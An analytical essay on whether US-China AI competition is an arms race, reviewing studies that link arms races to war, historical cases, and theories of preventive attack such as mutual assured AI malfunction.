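Even sincere fear can come from a mistake about what the other side wants. Plous (1985) argued in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* that the nuclear arms race was better described as a "perceptual dilemma" than as a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, each state most wants neither side to arm, as in an assurance game, but believes that its rival most wants to arm alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

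Each state therefore expects the other to arm whatever happens, and its own best choice is to arm too. So both arm, although they would have preferred that neither did. Each can also take the other's weapons as proof that it was right.

To correct the mistake, a state has to do something that a state seeking superiority would not, such as giving up a useful weapon first.

Plous drew on a survey of US senators, answers from stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and a review of both governments' declarations. This evidence is suggestive, but senators have a reason to present their country's aims as peaceful, and the stand-ins may not have answered as Soviet leaders would have.

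The evidence on AI does not fit a perceptual dilemma very well, because it is doubtful that the US government prefers mutual restraint. The White House's stated goal is dominance. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Politicians may exaggerate their appetite for competition, but on this evidence the administration would rather lead than have both countries hold back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If it expects large economic gains and little danger, it may even prefer a race over mutual restraint. A better understanding of China would then do little to slow it.

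Misperception seems to be mainly on the American side, whereas Plous described mistakes on both sides. Many people in Washington believe that China is racing to AGI, but Chinese policy gives that belief little support. Chinese leaders who believe that the United States wants to dominate AI can find evidence for it in the first line of the Action Plan.

Researchers and executives at AI companies are closer to Plous's description, since many of them say they would like everyone to slow down. But they have told one another this by signing the "Pacing the Frontier" statement together, and they lack a way to hold one another to a slowdown.

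Governments act on what they believe the payoffs are, so their preferences could change. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the perceived cost of losing control of AI is rising, which makes an agreement more likely. It cites a progression from expert warnings in 2023 to new government institutions by 2025. Vance's speech that year suggests the opposite, and later signals have been mixed. Transformer cites a report that the American and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. But Bessent had also written that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting another nation set the global standard.

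### Companies and lost markets

Company executives talk about threats too, but they usually mean lost customers. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. If he was right, his company risked losing users and revenue, but it faced no threat of force.

Most complaints about distillation also concern commercial harm. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the world's largest open-weight model, and other Chinese companies were selling strong models cheaply. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that executives from Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese companies were closing the gap by distilling American models. Such copying can cost the American companies a great deal of money, but it isn't preparation for an attack on them.

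AI companies do have reason to fear cyberattacks. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI models sit in networked, privately owned data centres, which are easier to attack than the classified sites that hold nuclear secrets. At least one major AI company has already been breached and had proprietary data stolen. But the likely attackers are criminals and foreign intelligence services, and Google would not deter them by building a bigger data centre than Meta's.

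Some developers also fear that a rival will build superintelligence carelessly and lose control of it. Rendall and colleagues consider this the most novel danger of an AI race, since it could threaten everyone's survival, including the winner's. But a company could fear the same carelessness in a friendly partner, so this fear does not make two companies adversaries in the sense Gray's definition requires.

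In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, constrained only by money and physical limits. That is a fair description of how little regulation either race faces, but only the superpowers have reason to fear each other's armed forces.

### Race talk as lobbying

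Talk of a race is useful to anyone who wants something from the American government. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Transformer gives many examples. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, and cited the need to beat it as a reason to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website claiming that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

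Politicians make the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The paper argues that talk of a race weakens regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle.

Anthropic and Nvidia draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry with China, and each company's conclusion would help its own business. This is the best evidence that commercial interests shape these arguments. Anthropic sells access to its models and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Nvidia sells chips, calls the controls misguided, and says that America wins by sharing its technology. In July 2026, amid talk in Washington of banning open models, Nvidia's chief executive published an industry open letter about them.

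The supposed goal of the race has also changed. According to Transformer, key officials under President Biden wanted to reach AGI before China. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI a distraction, while his colleague David Sacks said that winning meant a world running on American technology. Talk of a race continued despite the new goal, as one would expect if the word were mainly a tool of persuasion.

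Critics of race talk are less independent of one another than they appear. Transformer's article draws heavily on a paper that its author wrote with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Ó hÉigeartaigh for the view that there is no real race and that American companies use the idea to attract resources and justify lighter regulation. Schmid and colleagues cite an earlier paper of his for the claim that race talk puts speed before safety. The examples of lobbying are real, but much of the interpretation comes from one person and his co-authors. Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

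These examples don't show that the fear is insincere, either. Transformer accepts that some advocates are true believers. Biden's officials restricted chip exports even though American companies lost sales as a result, and some of the people who shaped the policy had worked in research on catastrophic risks.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner shows how hard it is to separate the motives. In 2024 he published an essay warning that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and he called for a vast expansion of computing power and energy supply. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He may have written the essay to promote the fund, but someone who sincerely expected such a build-out would invest in it too.

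Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) sensibly recommends taking a more recent warning from Anthropic seriously, but not letting it become an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing.

Political scientists' criterion is what governments believe, regardless of who persuaded them. If lobbyists frighten a government into arming against China, that government still fears China, and China still has to respond to the weapons.

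### Whether race talk makes itself true

Another criticism is that talk of a race creates the race it describes. This is the main theme of *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays from Cambridge (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026). The Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of the collection, published under the same title (2026), warns that the framing could become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate. Verity Harding, formerly DeepMind's head of policy, argues that leaders who think they are in a life-or-death race will refuse to slow down or help anyone else. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* also reports the economist Diane Coyle's objection that the metaphor makes smaller countries feel they must choose a side.

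Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create a security dilemma, because it prompts investment that looks aggressive to the other side, whose response then seems to confirm that the race is real.

Lawrence Freedman, an emeritus professor of war studies at King's College London, puts the AI race in historical context, arguing that states can become trapped in competitions driven as much by domestic pressure as by real geopolitical need. The US Air Force's inflated estimates of Soviet missiles fit his argument. But it is in some tension with Harding's hopes, because governments will not end a competition by renaming it if industries and armed services keep it going for their own reasons.

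For talk of a race to become self-fulfilling, Chinese leaders would have to hear it and speed up in response. There is some evidence that such talk reaches people in China. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

There is much less evidence that Chinese leaders have sped up in response. China's "AI Plus" plan, published after the Action Plan, still prioritized adoption. Transformer argues both that China is not racing to AGI and that the story of a race could be self-fulfilling. Both claims can be true, but if they are, eight or nine years of American talk about a race have not yet produced one. Rendall and colleagues treat a race as a future danger and urge the United States to avoid provoking one.

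American actions have had clearer effects than American words. Talk of a race helped to justify the chip controls, which gave China a reason to hurry. The argument that such talk spurs China on is most plausible in this indirect form, because it holds even if nobody in Beijing pays attention to American speeches.

Calling a contest a race doesn't rule out agreements, either. Harding recommends the space race as a model because diplomacy turned it into a rivalry with rules, while the White House cites it as a race that America won. Both descriptions are accurate. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and two and a half years later the United States landed the first people on the Moon.

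## Which arms races ended in war

People worry about an AI arms race partly because they expect arms races to end in war. The Roman writer Vegetius took the opposite view, advising anyone who wanted peace to prepare for war. Modern deterrence theory similarly holds that when a state arms, its rivals should be less inclined to attack because they would suffer greater losses. Political scientists have been testing both views against the historical record since the 1970s. Reviewing the early results in the *Handbook of War Studies* (1989), Randolph Siverson and Paul Diehl wrote that if there was any consensus, it was that "some arms races lead to war and some do not".

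### Four counts of disputes and wars

The usual test starts with a list of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers separate the disputes that followed a mutual build-up from the rest and count how many in each group became wars.

| Study | Wars after a mutual build-up | Wars without one | Ratio of the two rates | Share of all wars that followed a build-up |
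|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 disputes (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 | 88% |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 | 25% |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 | 45% |
| Miller (2025) | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.6 | 10% |

The first three counts cover disputes between major powers. Steven Miller's count uses his *mmb_war* data, which covers confrontations between strategic rivals of any size. He classifies a confrontation as a war if fighting between the two sides killed at least 1,000 people. His coding of build-ups is still provisional.

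Wallace thought his result showed that arms races were at least an important early warning of war. He applied it to the debate over SALT II, a proposed treaty to limit American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Nobody since has found a gap nearly as large. Part of the problem was that he explained how he had built his index but never released its values, and other researchers could not reproduce them.

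The world wars probably mattered more. In August 1914 Britain, France and Russia went to war with Germany and Austria-Hungary. Counted by pairs of states, that is six wars, although all six grew out of one crisis. One of the pairs is Britain and Austria-Hungary, which had hardly been arming against each other. Wallace split up both world wars in this way, and even included the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. Most of his evidence came from these two wars, so treating each pair as a separate case makes his sample look larger than it was.

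When Diehl recoded the cases, the war rate after a build-up fell from 82% to 23%. In his own summary, he gives 25% and says that almost 77% of the wars had no build-up before them, which implies slightly different counts from those in the table. He concluded that there was no apparent relationship between build-ups and war. Fourteen years later, Sample found a similar rate, 26%, but concluded that the relationship was strong. They disagreed mainly because she had three times as many disputes.

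Researchers in this debate used the chi-squared test, which compares the number of wars in each group with the number expected if build-ups made no difference. Diehl had 12 wars in 86 disputes, 13 of which followed a build-up. The expected number of wars among those 13 disputes was 12 × 13 / 86, or 1.8, and the actual number was 3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time, so Diehl had too few cases to show whether build-ups had no effect or nearly doubled the risk of war. Sample had 31 wars in 257 disputes, 53 of which followed a build-up. The expected number of wars among those 53 was 31 × 53 / 257, or 6.4, and the actual number was 14. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in 10,000.

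The figure of three in 10,000 overstates the strength of the evidence, because the test assumes that the disputes are independent of one another. Many involve the same two states a few years apart, and a large war still contributes several pairs. Sample removed the controversial pairs from the world wars, the most obvious source of this problem, and the results changed little.

Sample also noticed that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl recorded as peaceful were between countries that went to war with each other within five years. If those wars should count as outcomes of the races, the rates in the table are too low. A fair comparison would also have to count wars within five years of disputes without a build-up, because some of those countries may have gone to war soon afterwards too.

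The last column of the table is the strongest evidence against Wallace's idea that arms races give early warning of war. In Miller's data, a government that treated every mutual build-up as a sign of war would have been wrong in 75 of 95 cases and would have missed 180 of the 200 wars. Gibler and colleagues found an arms race before only 13 of the 79 wars between 1816 and 1992. Both counts depend on the 8% rule, which misses some real races, but it would have to miss a great many for arms races to normally precede wars.

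### Disputes that deterrence prevented

All four counts include only cases that began with a dispute, so they leave out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding a dispute. Deterrence theory predicts this effect, and leaving out such races can make arming look dangerous when it is not.

Suppose 100 pairs of states are in arms races and another 100 similar pairs are not. The racing pairs are cautious and have only 10 disputes, but those 10 are over matters serious enough to overcome their caution, and 3 become wars. The other pairs are less cautious and have 40 disputes, mostly minor, of which 4 become wars.

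| Invented example | 100 pairs in an arms race | 100 pairs not in one |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 10 | 40 |
| Wars | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per dispute | 30% | 10% |
| Wars per pair | 3% | 4% |

In the invented example, the racing pairs had slightly fewer wars, but a researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that arms races triple the risk of war. Sample found about the same ratio, so her result alone cannot rule out that arms races deter war.

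Gibler and colleagues could test this because they had identified their arms races without first looking for a dispute. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely than other rivals to have disputes and to go to war, with no sign of the caution in the example. They then used a selection model, which estimates the chance that a dispute starts separately from the chance that it becomes a war. This makes it less likely that hostility between the two states is mistaken for an effect of their weapons. Arms races were still associated with both the start of disputes and their escalation to war.

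This is the best answer in the literature to the selection problem, and it is evidence against the view that arms races deter war. Some races may still have done so, since an average can hide a few successes. The historical check that Gibler and colleagues used to confirm each race could also favour those that ended in war, because historians have written far more about the build-ups that preceded wars than about those that ended peacefully.

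### Rivalry as a common cause

Two states that hate each other are likely both to arm and to fight. Arms races and wars would therefore tend to occur together even if weapons had no effect on the risk of war, in which case persuading the two states to disarm would not reduce the danger.

Such an effect could easily be large enough to explain the figures. Suppose arming makes no difference to the chance of war, which is 10% for old enemies and 1% for other pairs. If old enemies make up 80% of the pairs that arm and 20% of those that don't, the war rates will be 8.2% and 2.8%, a ratio of almost three, again much like Sample's.

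In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl responded to Sample by asking whether the relationship between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. In a direct relationship, the arming itself would lead to war. In an indirect one, it would lead to war through something else, such as an alliance that a state joined because of an arms race and that later drew it into a war. In a spurious relationship, like the one just described, a third factor would be behind both. Crescenzi and Diehl argued that simple two-by-two tables could not be used to distinguish these possibilities, and asked for tests with more variables, more small states and less reliance on spending figures. Sample's reply, *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups* (1998), called their discussion "generally well-reasoned and valuable".

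Sample had by then done one of the tests they wanted. *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (1998) controlled for what the dispute was about, how often the two states had clashed before, how heavy a defence burden each carried and how evenly matched they were. Mutual build-ups still made escalation to war considerably more likely. Because a history of disputes is a fair proxy for rivalry, this counts against the view that rivalry fully explains the link between build-ups and war.

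In *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl found that arms races made war more likely in mature rivalries, in which two states had clashed many times. Arms races did not have the same effect early in a rivalry, when the states had had only a few disputes. The study covers 1816 to 2000 and uses Diehl's measure of build-ups.

The result supports a middle position. An arms race between two mature rivals made war more likely, so rivalry does not explain everything. But no such effect appeared between states with little history of conflict, as it should have if weapons were dangerous in themselves.

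Rider and his colleagues could still have mistaken a symptom of approaching war for a cause of it. Tension varies even within a mature rivalry, and governments often arm because they have come to think that war is likely. If they are right, the arms race will precede a war that was coming anyway. A count of past disputes does not measure how likely the two governments thought war was.

Sample disagreed with them about rivalry. In 2012 she divided disputes into those between rivals and those between other states, using three definitions of a rival, and found that mutual build-ups made war substantially more likely in both groups. Unlike them, she started with disputes and examined which became wars. An arms race between states with little history of rivalry may rarely lead to a dispute but make any dispute that does occur more dangerous.

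### Military spending and conflict since 1948

The best recent evidence for deterrence comes from two economists, Benmelech and Monteiro. Their *Military Spending and War* (2025) combines SIPRI's military spending figures with a list of every armed conflict since 1948 that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. Their data cover 161 countries over 75 years. They compared each country with itself at other times, controlling for worldwide trends and for whether the country had been in conflict the year before.

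In the data, when a country raised its military spending by 12%, the average year-to-year change, its chance of being in a conflict did not rise noticeably in the same year or over the next two or three. After ten years or more, it was about 0.6 percentage points lower. Countries were in conflict 26% of the time, so this is a relative fall of about 2.4%. A country that raised its spending by 12% every year for ten years would more than triple its military budget and reduce its chance of conflict from 26% to about 24%.

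Benmelech and Monteiro argue that their estimates probably overstate the harm from military spending, because governments that expect a war spend more beforehand. They therefore treat the estimates as an upper limit. The same reasoning applies to every study in the table of four counts, since some of the states that armed before those wars did so because they saw war coming.

The fall, however, came entirely from conflicts between governments and armed groups such as rebels. Military spending had no discernible effect on conflict between states, so their result is not about arms races. The fall also occurred only in more democratic countries. In the less democratic half, the same 12% increase went with a 0.84% rise in the risk of conflict, though they describe the effect there as small.

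They then turned to pairs of states, which is closer to the older research. They added up each pair's military spending and tested whether a higher total changed the chance of conflict between the two countries. For direct fighting, they found no statistically significant effect over any period up to 20 years. They found one only when they included indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. By that measure, an 11% rise in joint spending reduced the chance of conflict ten years later by a little over 5%. These pairs were in conflict only about 2% of the time, so the chance fell by about a tenth of a percentage point.

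Even this result depends on which pairs of countries one includes. Benmelech and Monteiro kept only pairs that had at least one direct or indirect conflict between 1948 and 2023, and the effect was no longer significant when they used all pairs. They restricted the sample because countries like Chile and Nigeria were never going to fight, so including them can only obscure the effect. But the restriction also removes enemies that armed heavily and never fought, even through proxies, and those are deterrence's best successes. Restricting the sample to strategic rivals, as Gibler and colleagues did, would have left out Chile and Nigeria without excluding any pair because it never fought.

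Adding up the two countries' spending also hides which of them is arming. If one country spends 90 and the other 10, the larger can raise the total by 11% by spending 101, even if the smaller spends no more than before. Wallace, Diehl and Sample all wanted to know what happens when both sides arm together. Benmelech and Monteiro's finding that more spending does not lead to conflict is good evidence about military budgets in general, but it provides little evidence about whether a race between two states leads to conflict.

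Their estimates also depended on the years included. When they repeated the short-run analysis using only the data up to a given year, higher spending was associated with more conflict for cutoff years until 1997, although the link had been weakening since the 1970s. In the wars that did happen, a 12% rise in the combined spending of everyone involved was associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year.

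### The change after 1945

Sample's *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (2002) extended the research from major powers to all states. She found that mutual build-ups made war more likely in disputes between two major powers or two minor powers, but not in disputes between a major power and a minor one. This may be because a minor power's arming seldom changes what a major power could do to it. In almost all circumstances, disputes over territory were much more likely than other disputes to become wars.

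She also found that among major powers after the Second World War, disputes that followed a mutual build-up were no longer more likely than other disputes to become wars. The United States and China are both major powers, and most of the evidence linking major-power arms races to war comes from before 1945.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation. In a 2000 study, Sample added them to her model and found that the chance of a dispute becoming a war during a mutual build-up fell to 5% when they were present. Gibler and colleagues found no war between two nuclear-armed states in their data, though disputes between such states were more common than usual. Some scholars explain this by the stability-instability paradox, in which two governments that feel sure neither will risk a nuclear war become bolder about smaller clashes.

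The data used by Gibler and colleagues end in 1993, before India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year after the tests, the two countries fought in the mountains around Kargil, in Kashmir. By the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, this was a war, so it is no longer true that nuclear states have never gone to war with each other. It fits the paradox quite well, because it stayed limited and India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir.

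Nuclear weapons cannot fully explain the change. Sample found that the patterns among minor states and in mixed disputes also changed substantially after 1945, and most minor states have never had nuclear weapons or a firm promise of protection from a state that had them. In the same period, two alliances divided Europe, most colonial empires broke up, and governments largely stopped annexing one another's territory, which had been the most dangerous subject of dispute.

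Another explanation is that major powers have fought each other too rarely since 1945 for much of a pattern to appear. The main exception is the Korean War, in which Chinese and American troops fought each other from late 1950. With so few wars, a statistical test will find no difference between cases with and without arms races, whatever effect arms races have. Sample's result therefore shows that the old relationship has not continued, but not that arms races between major powers have become safe.

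### Britain, Germany and the armies of 1914

The Anglo-German naval race is the usual example of an arms race that led to war. Germany passed the first of its naval laws in 1898, the two countries competed in battleships for more than a decade, and in August 1914 they went to war. Any count by pairs of countries will record this as a race followed by a war, but only a study of the case itself can show whether the people who decided to fight were thinking about the weapons.

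The order of events makes the connection between the Anglo-German naval race and the First World War much less clear. Germany had more or less conceded the race by February 1913, when Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built up its fleet, told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones. When an assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914, a British squadron was at Kiel on a friendly visit to the German navy. The crisis that followed began as a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia that had nothing to do with battleships.

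The build-up of armies is a better candidate than the naval race. After years of putting the fleet first, Germany passed laws to enlarge its army in 1912 and 1913, the second time by more than 100,000 men. France responded in August 1913 by keeping conscripts for three years instead of two. Russia adopted a programme to expand its peacetime army by roughly 40% by 1917. This build-up was faster than the naval one, involved the states whose decisions turned a Balkan crisis into a European war, and was still going on in July 1914. Germany's generals feared that they could not win a war once the Russian programme was complete, and some of them argued for fighting before then.

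The naval race still contributed, but indirectly. It pushed Britain closer to France, and by 1913 the two navies had divided their work, with most French battleships in the Mediterranean and the British fleet in home waters. This left France's northern coast exposed. On 2 August 1914, two days before Britain declared war over the invasion of Belgium, the British cabinet agreed to protect that coast from the German fleet. The case fits well with Crescenzi and Diehl's distinction between direct and indirect effects, which a table that records one arms race and one war cannot show.

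The 8% rule is also badly suited to the army build-ups before the First World War. It requires three years of rapid growth, and a build-up that began in 1912 reaches its third year only in 1914, when the figures include the war itself. Depending on how a researcher handles that year, the rule could exclude the most important build-up. Wallace's index has no such requirement, which is a point in its favour.

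### The United States and the Soviet Union

In February 1987 the Federation of American Scientists' *End of the Arms Race* reprinted Huntington's 1958 study. Its headline question was whether the US-Soviet nuclear race would end in war, end in arms control or "peter out". That December the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in 1991 they agreed on much larger cuts. The Soviet Union broke up later that year.

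The nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union is the standard example of an arms race without a war. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. But the case counts for less against the link between arms races and war than it seems to, because the usual measures may not record it as an arms race. The CIA estimated that Soviet military spending grew by only 4% to 5% a year for much of the 1960s and 1970s, well below the 8% that the rule requires. A researcher who applied the rule strictly would classify many of the period's disputes as having neither a build-up nor a war, and would count them as evidence that peace goes with the absence of an arms race.

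It is also hard to know how close the two countries came to war. They had serious crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, and many smaller disputes. Suppose 20 of these were dangerous and each had a 5% chance of becoming a war, the rate Sample estimated for build-ups with nuclear weapons present. The chance of avoiding war in all 20 would be 36%. Peace was therefore the likely outcome if nuclear deterrence worked very well, but it was also quite possible if deterrence worked only fairly well and both countries were lucky.

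Whether the outcome counts as peaceful also depends on the definition of conflict. Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots over Korea, the Soviet Union armed North Vietnam against the United States, and the United States armed the Afghans fighting the Soviet army. Millions of people died in those wars, few of them American or Soviet. Benmelech and Monteiro use a broader definition that includes supporting the other side's enemies, and under it the two countries were in conflict for much of the Cold War.

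### Ethiopia and Eritrea

Ethiopia and Eritrea went to war in May 1998, after a mutual build-up that can be dated from 1996. In a table of disputes, the case counts as a regional arms race that ended in war. Neither country had nuclear weapons or was a major power, and they were fighting over territory, so Sample's results would lead one to expect escalation.

But the two governments were probably not arming against each other in 1996. Their leaders had been allies in the war that overthrew Ethiopia's military regime in 1991, and Eritrea had become independent two years later with Ethiopia's consent. Each had other enemies. Eritrea had fought Yemen over the Hanish Islands in December 1995, Ethiopian troops were crossing into Somalia to attack Islamist militants, and both governments were hostile to Sudan. In late 1996 the United States offered both countries and Uganda $20 million in military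 aid to help contain Sudan. This looks like coincidental arming, or even arming against a common enemy.

Relations between Eritrea and Ethiopia broke down over currency and territory. Eritrea introduced its own currency in 1997, Ethiopia refused to treat it as equal to its own, and trade suffered. In May 1998, after a shooting near Badme, a small border town with little economic or military value, Eritrea sent in troops and tanks and occupied the area. An international claims commission later ruled that this attack had broken international law.

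The clearest action and reaction between Eritrea and Ethiopia came after their war had started. The first round of fighting died down in June 1998, and while mediators tried to arrange a settlement, both governments bought Russian-designed fighter jets. Eritrea acquired MiG-29s and Ethiopia acquired the larger Su-27. Fighting resumed in February 1999, nine months after the war began, and tens of thousands of soldiers died before the two countries made peace in December 2000. The arms race may well have made the second round deadlier, but it could not have caused the first, which came before it.

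## How AI competition could raise or lower the risk of war

Research on war can help explain how competition over AI could lead governments to fight, but the historical record does not give a probability that they will. Sample's war rates describe states already in a militarized dispute, and the build-ups in her data were military, whereas most AI spending is commercial. Each mechanism by which competition can lead to war requires certain conditions, and one can check how far AI meets them.

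### Why an expected loss of power can cause an attack

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Such wars are puzzling, since fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, and some peaceful division should leave both better off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such a division always exists when war is costly. But states cannot always commit to honouring it, and Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can then lead to war.

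Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for two years. If they fight this year, the war destroys 20% of the two-year total, and the winner takes the remaining 160. One state is declining, with an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance next year. Attacking now is therefore worth 80% of 160, or 128, to the declining state.

If the declining state waits, a war next year will be worth only 20% of 80, or 16, so its rival will have no reason to offer more than 16. Even if the rival gives up the whole 100 this year to keep the peace, the declining state gets 116 in all, less than the 128 it expects from attacking.

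Both states would prefer a deal that gave the declining state 130 and the rising state 70, since war is worth only 32 to the rising state. But the declining state can get 130 only if the rising state hands over at least 30 next year, when the declining state would accept as little as 16. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know the promise would be worthless.

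The table varies the example. The chance of winning a war now is 80% in every row.

| Years at stake | Chance of winning later | Share that war destroys | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 128 | 116 | Yes |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 128 | 132 | No |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 96 | 100 | No |
| 10 | 0% | 40% | 480 | 100 | Yes |
| 10 | 0% | 90% | 80 | 100 | No |

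A smaller shift in power or a more destructive war removes the declining state's reason to attack. Its decision also depends on how long it expects its weakness to last. A state that expected nine years of weakness would accept a war that destroyed 40% of everything, but a state that expected only one year would not.

Governments have faced this choice over nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before it could test a bomb. They decided against it, and China carried out its first test in October 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when a small air raid was enough and Iraq could do little to retaliate.

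### Fear of a decisive lead in AI

AI could cause a preventive war only if a government believed that a rival was about to gain overwhelming and lasting power from its AI, and that an attack could prevent this. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three scenarios for such a war over artificial general intelligence (AGI). They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses the same theory of commitment problems and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence.

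Burdette and Demelash also concluded that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. This is surprising because most people who worry about preventive war imagine a laggard attacking out of fear. A plausible explanation is that a state with AGI might think it could attack at little risk to itself, while a laggard would be attacking a country that might already be much stronger. If so, the greater danger would come from whichever country got AGI first, and American companies are currently ahead.

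Leaders' beliefs about AI affect the risk of a preventive attack more than AI's actual capabilities do. RAND also presented the same research as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI concluded from it that anyone who convinces leaders that AI will transform the world may also convince them that a rival's AI is worth attacking.

China's leaders may not want to attack even if they expect the United States to reach AGI first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller suggests that they might prefer to let the Americans do the expensive work and then copy and apply the results. In that case an attack would only slow the research China hoped to use. Mueller adds that they might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private company. The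 Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives them some reason for that doubt.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and model it on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project. It might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Because every state would expect this, none would make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a balance that may soon exist, not advocating attacks.

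In Powell's terms, MAIM would prevent the shift in power from starting. Theoretical work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, discussed in Political Violence at a Glance, supports this. They argue that shifts large enough to cause war usually come from a deliberate investment, such as a nuclear programme. If a rival can see the investment and would attack to stop it, a sensible state doesn't make it. War becomes likely when the rival can't tell whether the state is investing and has to guess.

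Governments would have to guess at each other's AI capabilities. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on countries observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents acknowledge. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are training. The leading companies also keep their strongest models unreleased, so even a government that tests every public model would underestimate what those companies can do.

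Sarah Kreps thinks this ambiguity is the main danger, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer than a slow one. In the same volume, Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Both could be right, since a fast race would shorten the period of uncertainty but make each month of it more dangerous.

Michael Mazarr of RAND raises further objections to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He sees no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so each side would scrutinise the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". He also thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking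 first, whereas MAIM needs both sides to be permanently ready to strike first.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM would also require AI projects to have security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage the work. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage by hacking or other covert means, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone. Better cybersecurity, though desirable in almost every other respect, would then make MAIM more dangerous.

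These objections are convincing against MAIM as a policy, but they don't remove the fear that led Hendrycks and his co-authors to propose it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the premises MAIM depends on. The first is that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States develops superintelligence. Chinese planning documents show little sign of this belief, and some Chinese experts doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence at all.

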